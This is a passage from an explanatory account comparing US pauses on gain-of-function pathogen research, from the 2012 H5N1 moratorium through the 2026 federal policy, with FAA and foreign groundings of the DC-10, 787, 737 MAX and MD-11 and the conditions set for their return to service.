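On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause to give governments and institutions time to discuss the rules. They would not do experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, or work with the strains that already did, but surveillance and vaccine research would continue. Like the biologists who paused before Asilomar, they were stopping their own work. They did not specify what the discussions had to achieve before the pause ended.

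At a small meeting convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva in February, participants favoured eventually publishing both papers in full and extending the pause. In March the NSABB read revised versions and withdrew its objection to publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June, but the pause on new experiments continued because several governments had still not decided what safety conditions to require.

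Forty scientists announced in January 2013 that the pause was over in countries that had settled their rules. Researchers in the United States, or with American funding, had to keep waiting. The US government published its rules the next month, Yandell reported at the time in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Under a new framework from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of NIH, officials would review proposals expected to produce H5N1 viruses that spread between mammals through the air. The pause had lasted a year and produced review procedures, but nobody had measured how likely an escape was.

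### Accidents in other laboratories

Three mishaps in the summer of 2014 revived the argument. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its staff in Atlanta might have come into contact with live anthrax, because one of its laboratories had sent out bacteria it wrongly believed it had killed. On 1 July a scientist clearing out a storeroom on NIH's campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and tests showed that some of the virus could still grow. Days later the CDC revealed that its flu laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to another government laboratory, where chickens infected with it died. Staff had taken weeks to tell the agency's leaders. Nobody fell ill in any of the three cases.

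None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but its defenders had relied on the quality of containment in the best laboratories, and these were among the best-funded in the country. The 2014 accidents bore directly on the safeguard in question, which was staff following procedures around dangerous microbes, whereas BSE had given Europeans a reason to distrust officials in general.

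In July a group of scientists who had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, including the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, called on researchers to curtail the creation of new potential pandemic viruses until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Another group, Scientists for Science, responded that such work could be done safely under existing rules.

### What the funding pause covered

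On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would stop funding certain experiments while it reviewed them. The pause covered three kinds of virus:

- influenza;
- SARS, the coronavirus that killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003;
- MERS, a related virus that had been infecting people since 2012, mostly in the Middle East.

The funding pause applied to projects that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air, as NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) later summarised it. Scientists could still study natural strains unless they expected their tests to strengthen the virus. The government also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily.

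Early reports counted 18 halted projects, but Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later put the number at 21. By the end of the pause, NIH had exempted ten of the 21, five on influenza and five on MERS, under a clause that let an agency's head allow work urgently needed for public health or national security.

The MERS projects showed how hard it was to decide which research to pause. Ordinary mice do not fall ill with MERS, so researchers who wanted to test drugs or vaccines had to breed susceptible mice or adapt the virus to mice. The pause covered adapting the virus because that makes it more harmful to a mammal, even though the adapted virus may well be less suited to people. The rule was therefore broad enough to stop some research that would protect people from the viruses it named.

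Laboratories stayed open. NIH redirected money for two bird flu projects it had approved in 2013 to other research within the same grants, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, an official record by ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness.

### Estimating the chance of an escape

Scientists had already published estimates of the danger that differed by a factor of millions. In December 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, used past infections in high-containment laboratories to estimate that a year of such flu research in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Given the possible death toll, that meant between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier, working from the precautions in his own laboratory, estimated that a virus would escape through an infected worker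 less than once in 33 billion years. He had multiplied the protection from a series of safeguards as if they failed independently.

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, to do a fuller study for the NSABB. Gryphon published a draft in December 2015 and a final report of about a thousand pages the following spring. It assessed accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits separately. For accidents, its analysts modeled how often workers make mistakes or equipment fails, whether someone becomes infected as a result, whether the infection spreads locally, and whether a local outbreak becomes a global one. For theft and attack, they relied partly on historical cases. They assessed benefits qualitatively, asking what each kind of experiment contributed to vaccines, drugs or surveillance and whether a safer method could do the same.

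A simplified calculation shows why such a model pays so much attention to transmissibility. Suppose that each infected person infects R others on average. In a standard simple model of an outbreak's early stages, the chance that one infected worker starts an outbreak that keeps growing is

1 − 1/R when R is above 1, and zero otherwise.

A virus with R = 0.8 always dies out. The chance that a virus does not die out is about 17 percent at R = 1.2 and 50 percent at R = 2. An experiment that raises R from 0.8 to 1.2 therefore creates a pandemic risk where there was none, even though the increase is modest.

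The yearly risk also depends on how often a worker becomes infected. If that rate is a, the yearly chance of a growing outbreak is roughly a(1 − 1/R). A modification that raises R from 1.2 to 2 therefore triples the risk, whatever a is. This let Gryphon compare the risks of a modified virus and its natural parent in the same laboratory without knowing a.

The study provided much less information about absolute risk, the quantity on which the two estimates from 2014 had differed. According to the report, data on human error in laboratories were too poor to predict reliably how often accidents would infect workers. Tripling a risk of one in a million matters much less than tripling a risk of one in a thousand. The study therefore helped officials rank experiments, but they could not use it to determine whether the riskiest ones were safe enough.

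Gryphon's ranking was still useful because it showed that many gain-of-function experiments added little risk, or produced viruses no more dangerous than strains laboratories already held. The most concerning changes included making coronaviruses more transmissible and helping seasonal flu evade existing immunity. Wain-Hobson complains that the study was mostly about biological risks and that Gryphon never weighed them against the supposed benefits. Gryphon did assess benefits, but in words rather than numbers, so they could not be subtracted from the estimated deaths. The NSABB had to weigh the risks against the benefits.

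### From the NSABB to P3CO

In May 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research posed risks large enough to need extra oversight. This was research that would produce a pathogen likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The board recommended that a panel with varied expertise review such proposals before the government funded them, and accepted that some experiments should not go ahead. It also asked the government to consider ways to oversee this research regardless of who funded it.

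The White House then issued guidance on 9 January 2017. ASPR's *History of Research Oversight Policies* explains that any department that adopted a review process consistent with the guidance would meet the requirement for lifting its own pause. Researchers therefore learned the precise condition for ending the pause, which was procedural, more than two years after it began. HHS adopted its process on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, three years and two months after it started.

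The new process was called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, or P3CO. It covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", a category that closely followed the NSABB's definition but applied to any pathogen, not just the three groups of virus in the pause. The definition excluded natural strains, as well as routine vaccine development and surveillance. If NIH wanted to fund a project, its program officials decided whether the project met the definition and, if so, sent it to a department-level group. The group considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the laboratory was competent to do the work.

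The pause allowed time for a risk study, a public debate and a standing procedure. But the main unknown, how often laboratory workers infect themselves, was about as uncertain at the end as at the start.

### Four projects in seven years

The P3CO group reviewed four projects between 2017 and 2025. Two were the bird flu projects whose money NIH had redirected in 2014. The group found them acceptable if changed to increase the benefits and lower the risks, and NIH released the funds in 2019. The journal *Science* identified them as Kawaoka's and Fouchier's, so the research that had set off the dispute was the first to pass the new review. The public learned of the approvals from journalists. The other two projects reached the group in 2019 and 2024, and it refused to fund the enhanced-pathogen work in either. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project but none of the 2024 one.

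According to the official record, the group required changes to two projects and rejected the dangerous part of the other two. This contradicts the claim in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that the group let almost all the experiments proceed without modification. The magazine's criticism that few projects reached the group is stronger. NIH, which wanted to fund the research, also decided which proposals needed the tougher review, and it referred only two new ones in seven years.

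Critics infer that NIH was filtering out cases that deserved review. Their main example is the US-funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH staff asked EcoHealth Alliance, the American organisation that held the grant, about the planned experiments. They decided the pause did not apply, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people, but told EcoHealth to stop and report if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. NIH later told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported such a result, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses were too distantly related to the one that caused COVID-19 to have been its source. Even so, the episode suggests that a definition limited to viruses already likely to spread among people leaves out work meant to find out whether a virus could.

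Defenders draw the opposite conclusion from the same count. They say that the definition was narrow on purpose, that few scientists wanted to do this kind of experiment, and that the prospect of a long review discouraged some who did. If so, two refusals out of four would suggest that the group took its job seriously. The count alone doesn't show which side is right, because nobody outside NIH saw a full list of the proposals that its officials considered but did not refer.

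By 2024 the White House had partly accepted the critics' case. It issued a policy that would subject more studies to special review, though University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that it was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Funding agencies would still decide which experiments needed it. The policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025).

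### Executive Order 14292

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The Trump administration favoured the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, but scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about its origin. The first pause, by contrast, followed confirmed laboratory accidents.

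The new pause was much wider than the old one. It applied to any infectious agent or toxin and listed seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts. Research counted as dangerous only if it could also have significant consequences for society.

To carry out the order, NIH stopped taking new applications for such research on 7 May and, in its *Implementation Update* (2025), told grant holders to look for it in their own projects and find safe ways to halt it. On 18 June it announced that it would end support for projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in force, according to the text that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers. *Science* reported that summer that NIH had suspended dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis, although the debate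 had started over flu and coronavirus research.

The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. The administration had suspended the riskiest work immediately but left the rules for related work uncertain. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older rules, which the 2024 policy was meant to replace, still applied. The replacement policy was dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order, and NIH published it on 28 July.

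### A prohibition with review at its edges

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and P3CO. It sorts research into three groups.

| Research | Federal funding |
| --- | --- |
| Dangerous gain-of-function: seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven listed outcomes, and could have significant negative consequences for society | Prohibited |
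| Potential dangerous gain-of-function: "could potentially" lead to one of those outcomes, with the same consequences | Allowed only if an independent body recommends it after checking that it does not fall in the first group |
| Research abroad | Prohibited with countries, institutions or people on a list of concern; otherwise allowed, in risky cases only after an assessment of the host country's oversight |

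The first group explicitly includes mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Immune systems might fail to recognise these organisms. The prohibition does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person, but anyone who proposes to make a computer-designed organism must follow the rules.

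A scientist whose proposal might fall in the second group has to go through several stages:

1. The scientist decides whether the work meets either definition and confirms this in writing.
2. The scientist and a review panel at the university, with at least five members, prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, including changes to the experiments that ensure no dangerous gain-of-function work takes place.
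4. A single review body for the whole government examines the file, within 90 days where practicable, and makes a recommendation.
5. If the agency pays for the work, the university's panel checks it every year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist has to stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

Under P3CO, a group could approve the creation of an enhanced pandemic pathogen if the benefits justified the risks. The new review body has no such power. It must establish that a project is outside the prohibited class, and the risk plan may not be used to permit prohibited work. However, a footnote directs officials to weigh the value of medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, against the potential harm. Agencies can also ask for a review within 30 days in a declared emergency or for national security. The agencies will have to work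 out how these provisions fit with a flat prohibition.

The new policy shifts the first decision from NIH staff to the scientists and their universities. Anyone who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Deliberately false statements can bring further penalties. The review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. These audits partly answer the complaint that nobody outside NIH could check which proposals it had passed over.

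### Why the suspension continues

The suspension that began in May 2025 continues under the policy. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay paused until the agencies have issued guidance on how to apply the policy and the new review mechanisms exist. NIH will then lift the suspension and send the flagged projects through the new process. Any project found to be dangerous gain-of-function research will not resume, so for that research the pause has already become a ban.

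The review body was due by 18 October 2026, 90 days after 20 July, and guidance to universities was due by 17 November, after 120 days. Another passage of the same policy gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance, so officials who miss the November date can still claim to be on time for two more months. Universities also have until 16 January to appoint their panels and write their procedures, and they cannot submit a potentially dangerous project until they have done so.

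In late November 2026, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed the NIH guidance as something to watch for and the flagged projects as paused. It had no news of the review body. Its newest entry was dated 16 November, a day before the deadline, so it may not have included a very recent notice. A laboratory whose project NIH suspended in June 2025 had by then waited 17 months. The pause that began in 2014 lasted more than twice as long, but NIH exempted almost half of the projects it had stopped.

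A delay does not directly harm the agencies, since the suspension continues by default and the affected researchers have to wait. Much the same happened in 2017, when HHS took eleven months to turn the White House guidance into a procedure.

### What virologists object to

Several objections concern the wording. The American Society for Microbiology, the main professional body in the field, called the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written". Suppose a laboratory tests how easily a common bacterium becomes resistant to a new antibiotic, which antibiotic developers need to know. The experiment can work only if some bacteria become resistant, and resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the project is prohibited, reviewable or neither then depends on whether the resistant strain could have "significant negative" consequences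 for society, and two reasonable panels could disagree about that.

Lawyers writing for Mondaq (2026) likewise point out that no simple list of pathogens settles which group a project falls in. The policy helps somewhat by defining potential in terms of what experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", but it attaches no number to that phrase or to "substantial risk". Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control, told *Science* that the results could range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the summary in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges the agencies to adopt objective, published criteria, which would come in the guidance that the suspended projects are waiting for.

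Others fear that the policy will stop valuable research. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat illness (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, suspects that the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

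Wain-Hobson (2026) dismisses these complaints. He sees no reason why NIH would want to discourage research in its own field, and says the seven categories largely repeat a list that a national expert committee drew up in 2004. The overlap shows only that the categories are familiar, because the 2004 committee, led by the biologist Gerald Fink, proposed them as a signal for extra review, while the new policy uses a similar list to define what the government will not fund. In *Headwinds and harm* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), he also challenges supporters to give one example of dangerous, as opposed to ordinary, gain-of-function research that has helped with diagnostics, drugs or vaccines.

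One possible example is remdesivir, later a treatment for COVID-19. In 2017, researchers tested it in mice infected with a SARS virus that had been adapted to make mice ill. The 2014 pause would have covered making such a virus, because the adaptation makes it more harmful to a mammal. Wain-Hobson could fairly reply that a mouse-adapted virus is no more dangerous to people, so making one is not the kind of research he opposes. Much of the disagreement about benefits arises because the two sides count different experiments. The bird flu experiments are harder for supporters to defend, because nobody can point to a vaccine or drug that clearly depended on them.

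NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy in the Wall Street Journal by recalling that the physicist Enrico Fermi calculated the chance of a disaster before he started the first nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in 1942. He wrote that federally funded researchers would now take the same care. But Fermi could work from measured properties of uranium and graphite, whereas Gryphon had found that nobody had adequate data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. The policy asks panels to assess risks and benefits without providing those data or a programme to collect them.

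### The two federal pauses compared

Both pauses worked through federal money, and both centred on experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. Their terms and outcomes differ a good deal:

| | 2014–2017 | Since May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background | Accidents at government laboratories | Dispute over the origin of COVID-19 |
| Scope | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any biological agent or toxin with one of seven outcomes |
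| Relief during the pause | Ten of 21 projects exempted | Suspension until agencies issue guidance and a review body exists |
| Risk study | Gryphon's report | None published with the policy |
| Result for the riskiest work | Case-by-case review, with approval possible | No federal funding |
| Result for borderline work | Mostly ordinary grant review | Independent review before funding |

Officials did not know how likely a laboratory escape was when they adopted P3CO in 2017, and they still did not know in 2026. Under P3CO, they asked whether a particular project's benefits justified accepting a poorly known risk. Under the 2026 policy, they decided that no benefit could justify that risk for the most dangerous class of research. The approach changed because COVID-19 had killed millions of people, which made a pandemic easier to imagine, and because political control had passed to people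 who believed that research had probably caused the COVID-19 pandemic. New measurements of laboratory accidents did not drive the change.

An outright prohibition has one practical advantage over P3CO, which is that it does not require a panel to estimate a risk that nobody can estimate. But the definition alone then decides which projects are banned, even though those just outside it can proceed after review. Case-by-case review tolerates a vague definition better, so wording that was workable under the old policy now causes alarm.

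### Work without federal money

Neither pause could stop experiments that the government did not fund. In 2014 the government could only ask privately funded researchers to pause voluntarily. The P3CO framework that followed covered only projects that HHS was considering for funding, although the NSABB had advised the government to look for ways to oversee research it did not fund.

A 2022 case at Boston University showed the gap in federal review. Researchers there made a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus and tested it in mice. NIH asked whether they should have sought its review. The university replied that they didn't need to because the university had paid for the experiments, and that its own safety committee and the city's health authority had approved them. That autumn Karmella Haynes, a member of the NSABB, agreed that a policy covering everyone would be ideal but added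 that enforcing one was "beyond our charge", as quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022).

The 2026 policy narrows the gap for universities. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must evaluate all its research against the definitions, including work that others fund, and report any potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder each year. The government will therefore know more about such work, but the outright prohibition still covers only research it funds. A company with no federal money has no duty to report. The government "strongly encourages" such companies to adopt similar oversight and warns that not doing so may count against them if they later seek grants or contracts.

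According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take a new law. Executive Order 14292 had also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, and a working group of officials is to explore the options. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists bills that would set up independent federal review or ban federally funded work. Such a ban would still leave private laboratories free to continue without federal funding.

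## Aircraft groundings and the conditions for return to service

Aviation regulators usually give airlines clearer conditions for flying grounded aircraft again than NIH gave virologists for resuming suspended projects. They list the parts to replace, the checks to run on each aircraft and any new training for pilots. They have often set these conditions before investigators had finished explaining the accident.

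### Three ways to ground an airliner

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an airliner's design once the manufacturer has shown, by analysis and tests, that the design meets the safety regulations. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The holder of the type certificate remains responsible for the design as long as the aircraft fly, even if another company designed them. Boeing took on this responsibility for McDonnell Douglas aircraft when the two companies merged in 1997.

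The FAA has three main tools for stopping a whole type:

- It can suspend the type certificate, as it did with the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in 1979.
- It can issue an emergency order, which takes effect at once if the FAA's administrator believes that there is an emergency affecting air safety. The FAA used one for the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.
- It can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying an aircraft type. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 and the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 in 2025 this way.

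Most airworthiness directives are routine and give airlines months to do a repair. The FAA sends an emergency directive straight to the owners, who must obey it as soon as they receive it. Before issuing any directive, the agency must find that an aircraft has an unsafe condition and that others of the same design probably have it or will develop it. It normally has to publish a proposal and take comments first, but it can skip that step for good cause. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2025), which grounded the MD-11 and its relatives, invited comments only after the ban was in force.

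An FAA directive applies to aircraft registered in the United States. Other countries decide what their own airlines may fly and who may enter their airspace, but they usually follow the authority of the country that designed the aircraft, because that authority knows the design best.

### How a grounded type returns

An emergency directive contains little about how the grounding will end. The MD-11 order prohibited flight until owners had inspected and corrected each aircraft by a method that a named FAA manager had approved, and on the day the FAA issued it no such method existed. The 787 directive had the same form. At the start, then, the exit condition specified who had to agree, and engineers supplied the technical content later, in roughly four steps:

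1. The manufacturer works out what failed and designs a fix.
2. It proposes a means of compliance, meaning the tests and analyses that will show that the repaired aircraft meets the regulations.
3. The FAA reviews the results and approves the fix, either as a method under the existing directive or in a new directive that lists the work.
4. Mechanics do the work on each aircraft and record it, and pilots retrain if their procedures have changed.

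Under the fourth step, each aircraft stays grounded until it has been repaired, even after the fix is approved. An airline that has repaired two of its jets can therefore fly only those two.

The regulations also define in advance what counts as safe enough. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer and the FAA can therefore argue about whether a fix meets the standard without first negotiating the standard, which the biologists at Asilomar had to do.

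### The 737 MAX after the first crash

On 29 October 2018 a nearly new 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight that sensor was wrong by about 20 degrees, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots pulled it back up.

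On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive but did not ground the aircraft. Airlines had to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots who met the problem to switch off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and adjust the stabiliser by hand. Boeing meanwhile began rewriting the software.

FAA engineers then estimated the risk of leaving the design unchanged. In an analysis dated 3 December 2018, which a committee of the House of Representatives made public a year later, they projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. They assumed that the fleet would be 4,800 aircraft flying for 45 years and that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to a false activation.

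A rough calculation suggests why officials could accept that forecast and still let the aircraft fly. The risk was plainly unacceptable over 45 years but looked small over the time needed to write new software. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 45 years, or 216,000 aircraft-years, is one crash per 14,400 aircraft-years. Some 350 MAX aircraft were in service, so over ten months they would fly about 290 aircraft-years and have about a 2 percent chance of another such crash.

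The estimate relied on the FAA's assumption that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly to the fault, for which it had little evidence. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and recovered after an extra pilot in the cockpit suggested switching off the motor. A crew facing several alarms at once might not think of that. In the simple model of a pause, officials' estimate of p, the chance of harm, depended mostly on a guess about human behaviour.

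The second crash came on 10 March 2019, 97 days after the analysis, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX went down minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The crew switched off the motor, as the directive instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's wheel by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. At the rate the FAA had estimated, the chance of another crash within those 97 days was under 1 percent. The FAA may have been unlucky, but it is much more likely that its estimate was too low.

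### The order in which countries acted

| Date in March 2019 | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes |
| 11 | China and Indonesia ground the type; the FAA tells other authorities that it still considers the aircraft airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain and others follow, and then the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for the whole EU |
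| 13 | Canada bars the type in the morning, and the United States grounds it that afternoon |

On 12 March the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, announced that the agency's review showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave no basis for a grounding. The FAA had more data on the MAX than any other authority but was among the last to act, because it required evidence that the aircraft was dangerous, in particular evidence that connected the two crashes. The Chinese authority had much the same facts but required evidence that the aircraft was safe. It acted because two new aircraft of the same type had crashed during climb within five months and nobody could yet explain the second crash.

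The FAA changed its position and grounded the MAX when refined satellite data showed that the Ethiopian flight had climbed and dived much as the Lion Air flight had, and wreckage at the site also suggested that the crashes were similar. Most other countries had already closed their airspace to the MAX by then, which suggests that the FAA's authority, though legally the strongest, was not what grounded the plane outside North America.

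### What the FAA required in November 2020

The FAA lifted its emergency order on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. On the same day it issued an airworthiness directive that listed what airlines had to do to each aircraft before it could carry passengers:

- install new flight control software;
- install new display software that warns pilots when the two angle sensors disagree;
- reroute some of the wiring that controls the stabiliser;
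- add revised emergency procedures to the flight manual;
- test the angle sensors and make a flight without passengers.

The new MCAS compares the two sensors and shuts itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always counteract it by pulling back on the control column. Each change removes a condition that had let one faulty sensor bring down an aircraft.

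Two of the requirements dealt with faults that played no part in either crash. In June 2019 FAA pilots in a simulator found that a failing microprocessor in the flight control computer might also move the stabiliser, and Boeing redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two flight computers check each other. Later that year a wiring review found places where wires ran so close together that a short circuit could move the stabiliser too. These discoveries partly explain why the grounding lasted as long as it did. They are also the best evidence that the time was useful, since nobody was looking for these faults while the aircraft was flying.

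The FAA relied on several kinds of evidence. Its pilots and engineers flew certification tests from 29 June to 1 July 2020. In August it published its draft directive and took public comments for 45 days, as it normally does for non-emergency rules. In September, airline pilots from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU tested the proposed training in a simulator near London. The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, a former airline captain, also flew the aircraft himself, which probably did more to build public confidence than to inform the engineering review.

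Every MAX pilot had to train in a full simulator, a cost Boeing had tried to spare its customers when it designed the aircraft. The FAA also imposed a condition on Boeing's conduct rather than on any part of the aircraft. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and government inspectors examined each of the several hundred that Boeing had built and parked during the grounding.

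### What EASA added

EASA had traditionally accepted most of the FAA's work on American aircraft. In September 2019 EASA's director, Patrick Ky, set out the agency's own conditions for the MAX's return to service. EASA would approve every design change itself, review the wider flight control system independently, and make sure that investigators understood both accidents and that crews were properly trained. Its pilots made test flights in Vancouver in September 2020, and it cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA.

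EU airlines had to do most of what the FAA required, with some additions. EASA let pilots pull a circuit breaker to stop a false stall warning, which shakes the control column violently and had distracted both crews. It temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision landing approaches that depend on the autopilot. Boeing also agreed to develop a third source of angle data, which would let a computer determine which of two disagreeing sensors was wrong.

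That last item concerned the aircraft's basic design. EASA judged the aircraft safe with two sensors and the new software, and accepted a promise to add the third source later as an improvement. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had similarly postponed its harder requirements to fixed dates.

China was the first country to ground the MAX and one of the last to let it fly again. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023, 46 months after they had stopped. No later discovery by Chinese engineers explained the delay. By then China's relations with the United States had deteriorated and it was preparing to sell a competing aircraft, so many observers suspected that trade had influenced the decision. A country can ground an aircraft for safety reasons and then keep it grounded for other reasons.

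### The DC-10 in 1979

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago and crashed, killing 271 people on board and two on the ground. The FAA first ordered inspections, which found damage in the engine supports of other DC-10s. On 6 June it suspended the DC-10's type certificate, which led to the grounding of 274 aircraft worldwide, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The FAA lifted the suspension on 13 July, after 37 days.

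By then engineers knew what had broken and how. American's mechanics had removed the engine together with its pylon, the structure that holds it under the wing, and used a forklift to put both back. McDonnell Douglas recommended taking the engine off first. The forklift could press the pylon against the wing and crack the pylon's rear support. Inspectors could look for that crack and the FAA could forbid the procedure, so within weeks the agency had an exact condition for letting the planes fly again.

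The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, published its conclusions in December 1979, five months after the DC-10 returned to service. It blamed the maintenance damage but also criticised the design, which was easy to damage during maintenance and let the slats, the wing panels that add lift at low speed, retract when the engine tore out the hydraulic lines. The common account that the DC-10 was cleared because mechanics were at fault leaves out the NTSB's criticism of the design.

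### The 787 battery failures

Investigators of the DC-10 could interpret marks that mechanics had left, but the 787's battery failures destroyed most of the evidence of their cause. On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. On 16 January another battery overheated on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the 787 the same day, when about 50 were in service.

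Boeing had estimated during certification that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when two batteries failed. At Boeing's rate, the expected number of failures in that time was about 0.005, and the chance of two or more was about one in 75,000. The two failures were enough to show that the estimate was wrong, but they did not show what was wrong with it.

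Investigators established that one of the battery's eight cells had short-circuited internally and overheated, and that the heat had spread to the other cells. In its final report, in late 2014, the NTSB could not say for certain what had caused the first short circuit. Japanese investigators could not say for certain in their own case either.

The FAA approved Boeing's repair on 19 April 2013, 93 days after the grounding and a few days before the NTSB held a hearing on how the battery had been certified. Boeing's engineers had listed about 80 possible causes and designed against all of them. They put more insulation between the cells, limited the charging voltage more tightly, and enclosed the battery in a steel box with a pipe that vented smoke and gas outside the aircraft. If a cell failed anyway, the box was meant to keep a fire from starting or spreading.

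Regulators can sometimes set an exact condition for ending a pause without knowing what caused the failure. The FAA knew which component had failed and what the failure did, and it could test whether the new box contained the damage. Experience has mostly supported that judgment. In January 2014 a cell overheated in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita, near Tokyo, so the short circuits had not stopped, but the damage stayed inside the box.

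### The MD-11 and the Louisville crash

The longest grounding since the MAX involved the MD-11, a derivative of the DC-10. On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 freighter lost its left engine and pylon as it lifted off from Louisville, Kentucky. It climbed about 30 feet, hit a warehouse roof beyond the runway and burned. The crash killed all three pilots and 11 people on the ground, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, and one of the injured died later.

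UPS stopped flying its MD-11s on 7 November on Boeing's recommendation, and the FAA grounded the type by emergency directive the next day. On 14 November the agency extended the directive to the DC-10 and the MD-10, which have similar pylons, bringing the total to 167 aircraft registered in the United States. The FAA acted while the cause of the engine's detachment was still under investigation, as it noted in the directive. After the Lion Air crash, it had let the MAX keep flying with new instructions. This time it did not wait for a second accident, perhaps because video showed the engine coming off, and perhaps because grounding old freighters does not strand passengers.

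The agency would not even let owners fly empty aircraft home for repair. The MAX order had allowed such flights.

### A bearing that Boeing judged no danger to flight

Each of the MD-11's wing engines hangs from a pylon attached to the wing at several points. At the rear, two side-by-side metal lugs hold a steel bearing, and a bolt through the bearing joins the pylon to the wing. The bearing is a ball inside a ring called a race. Fatigue cracks started in a lubricant groove on the race's inner face. Once the race broke, it put extra load on the lugs, which then cracked and broke.

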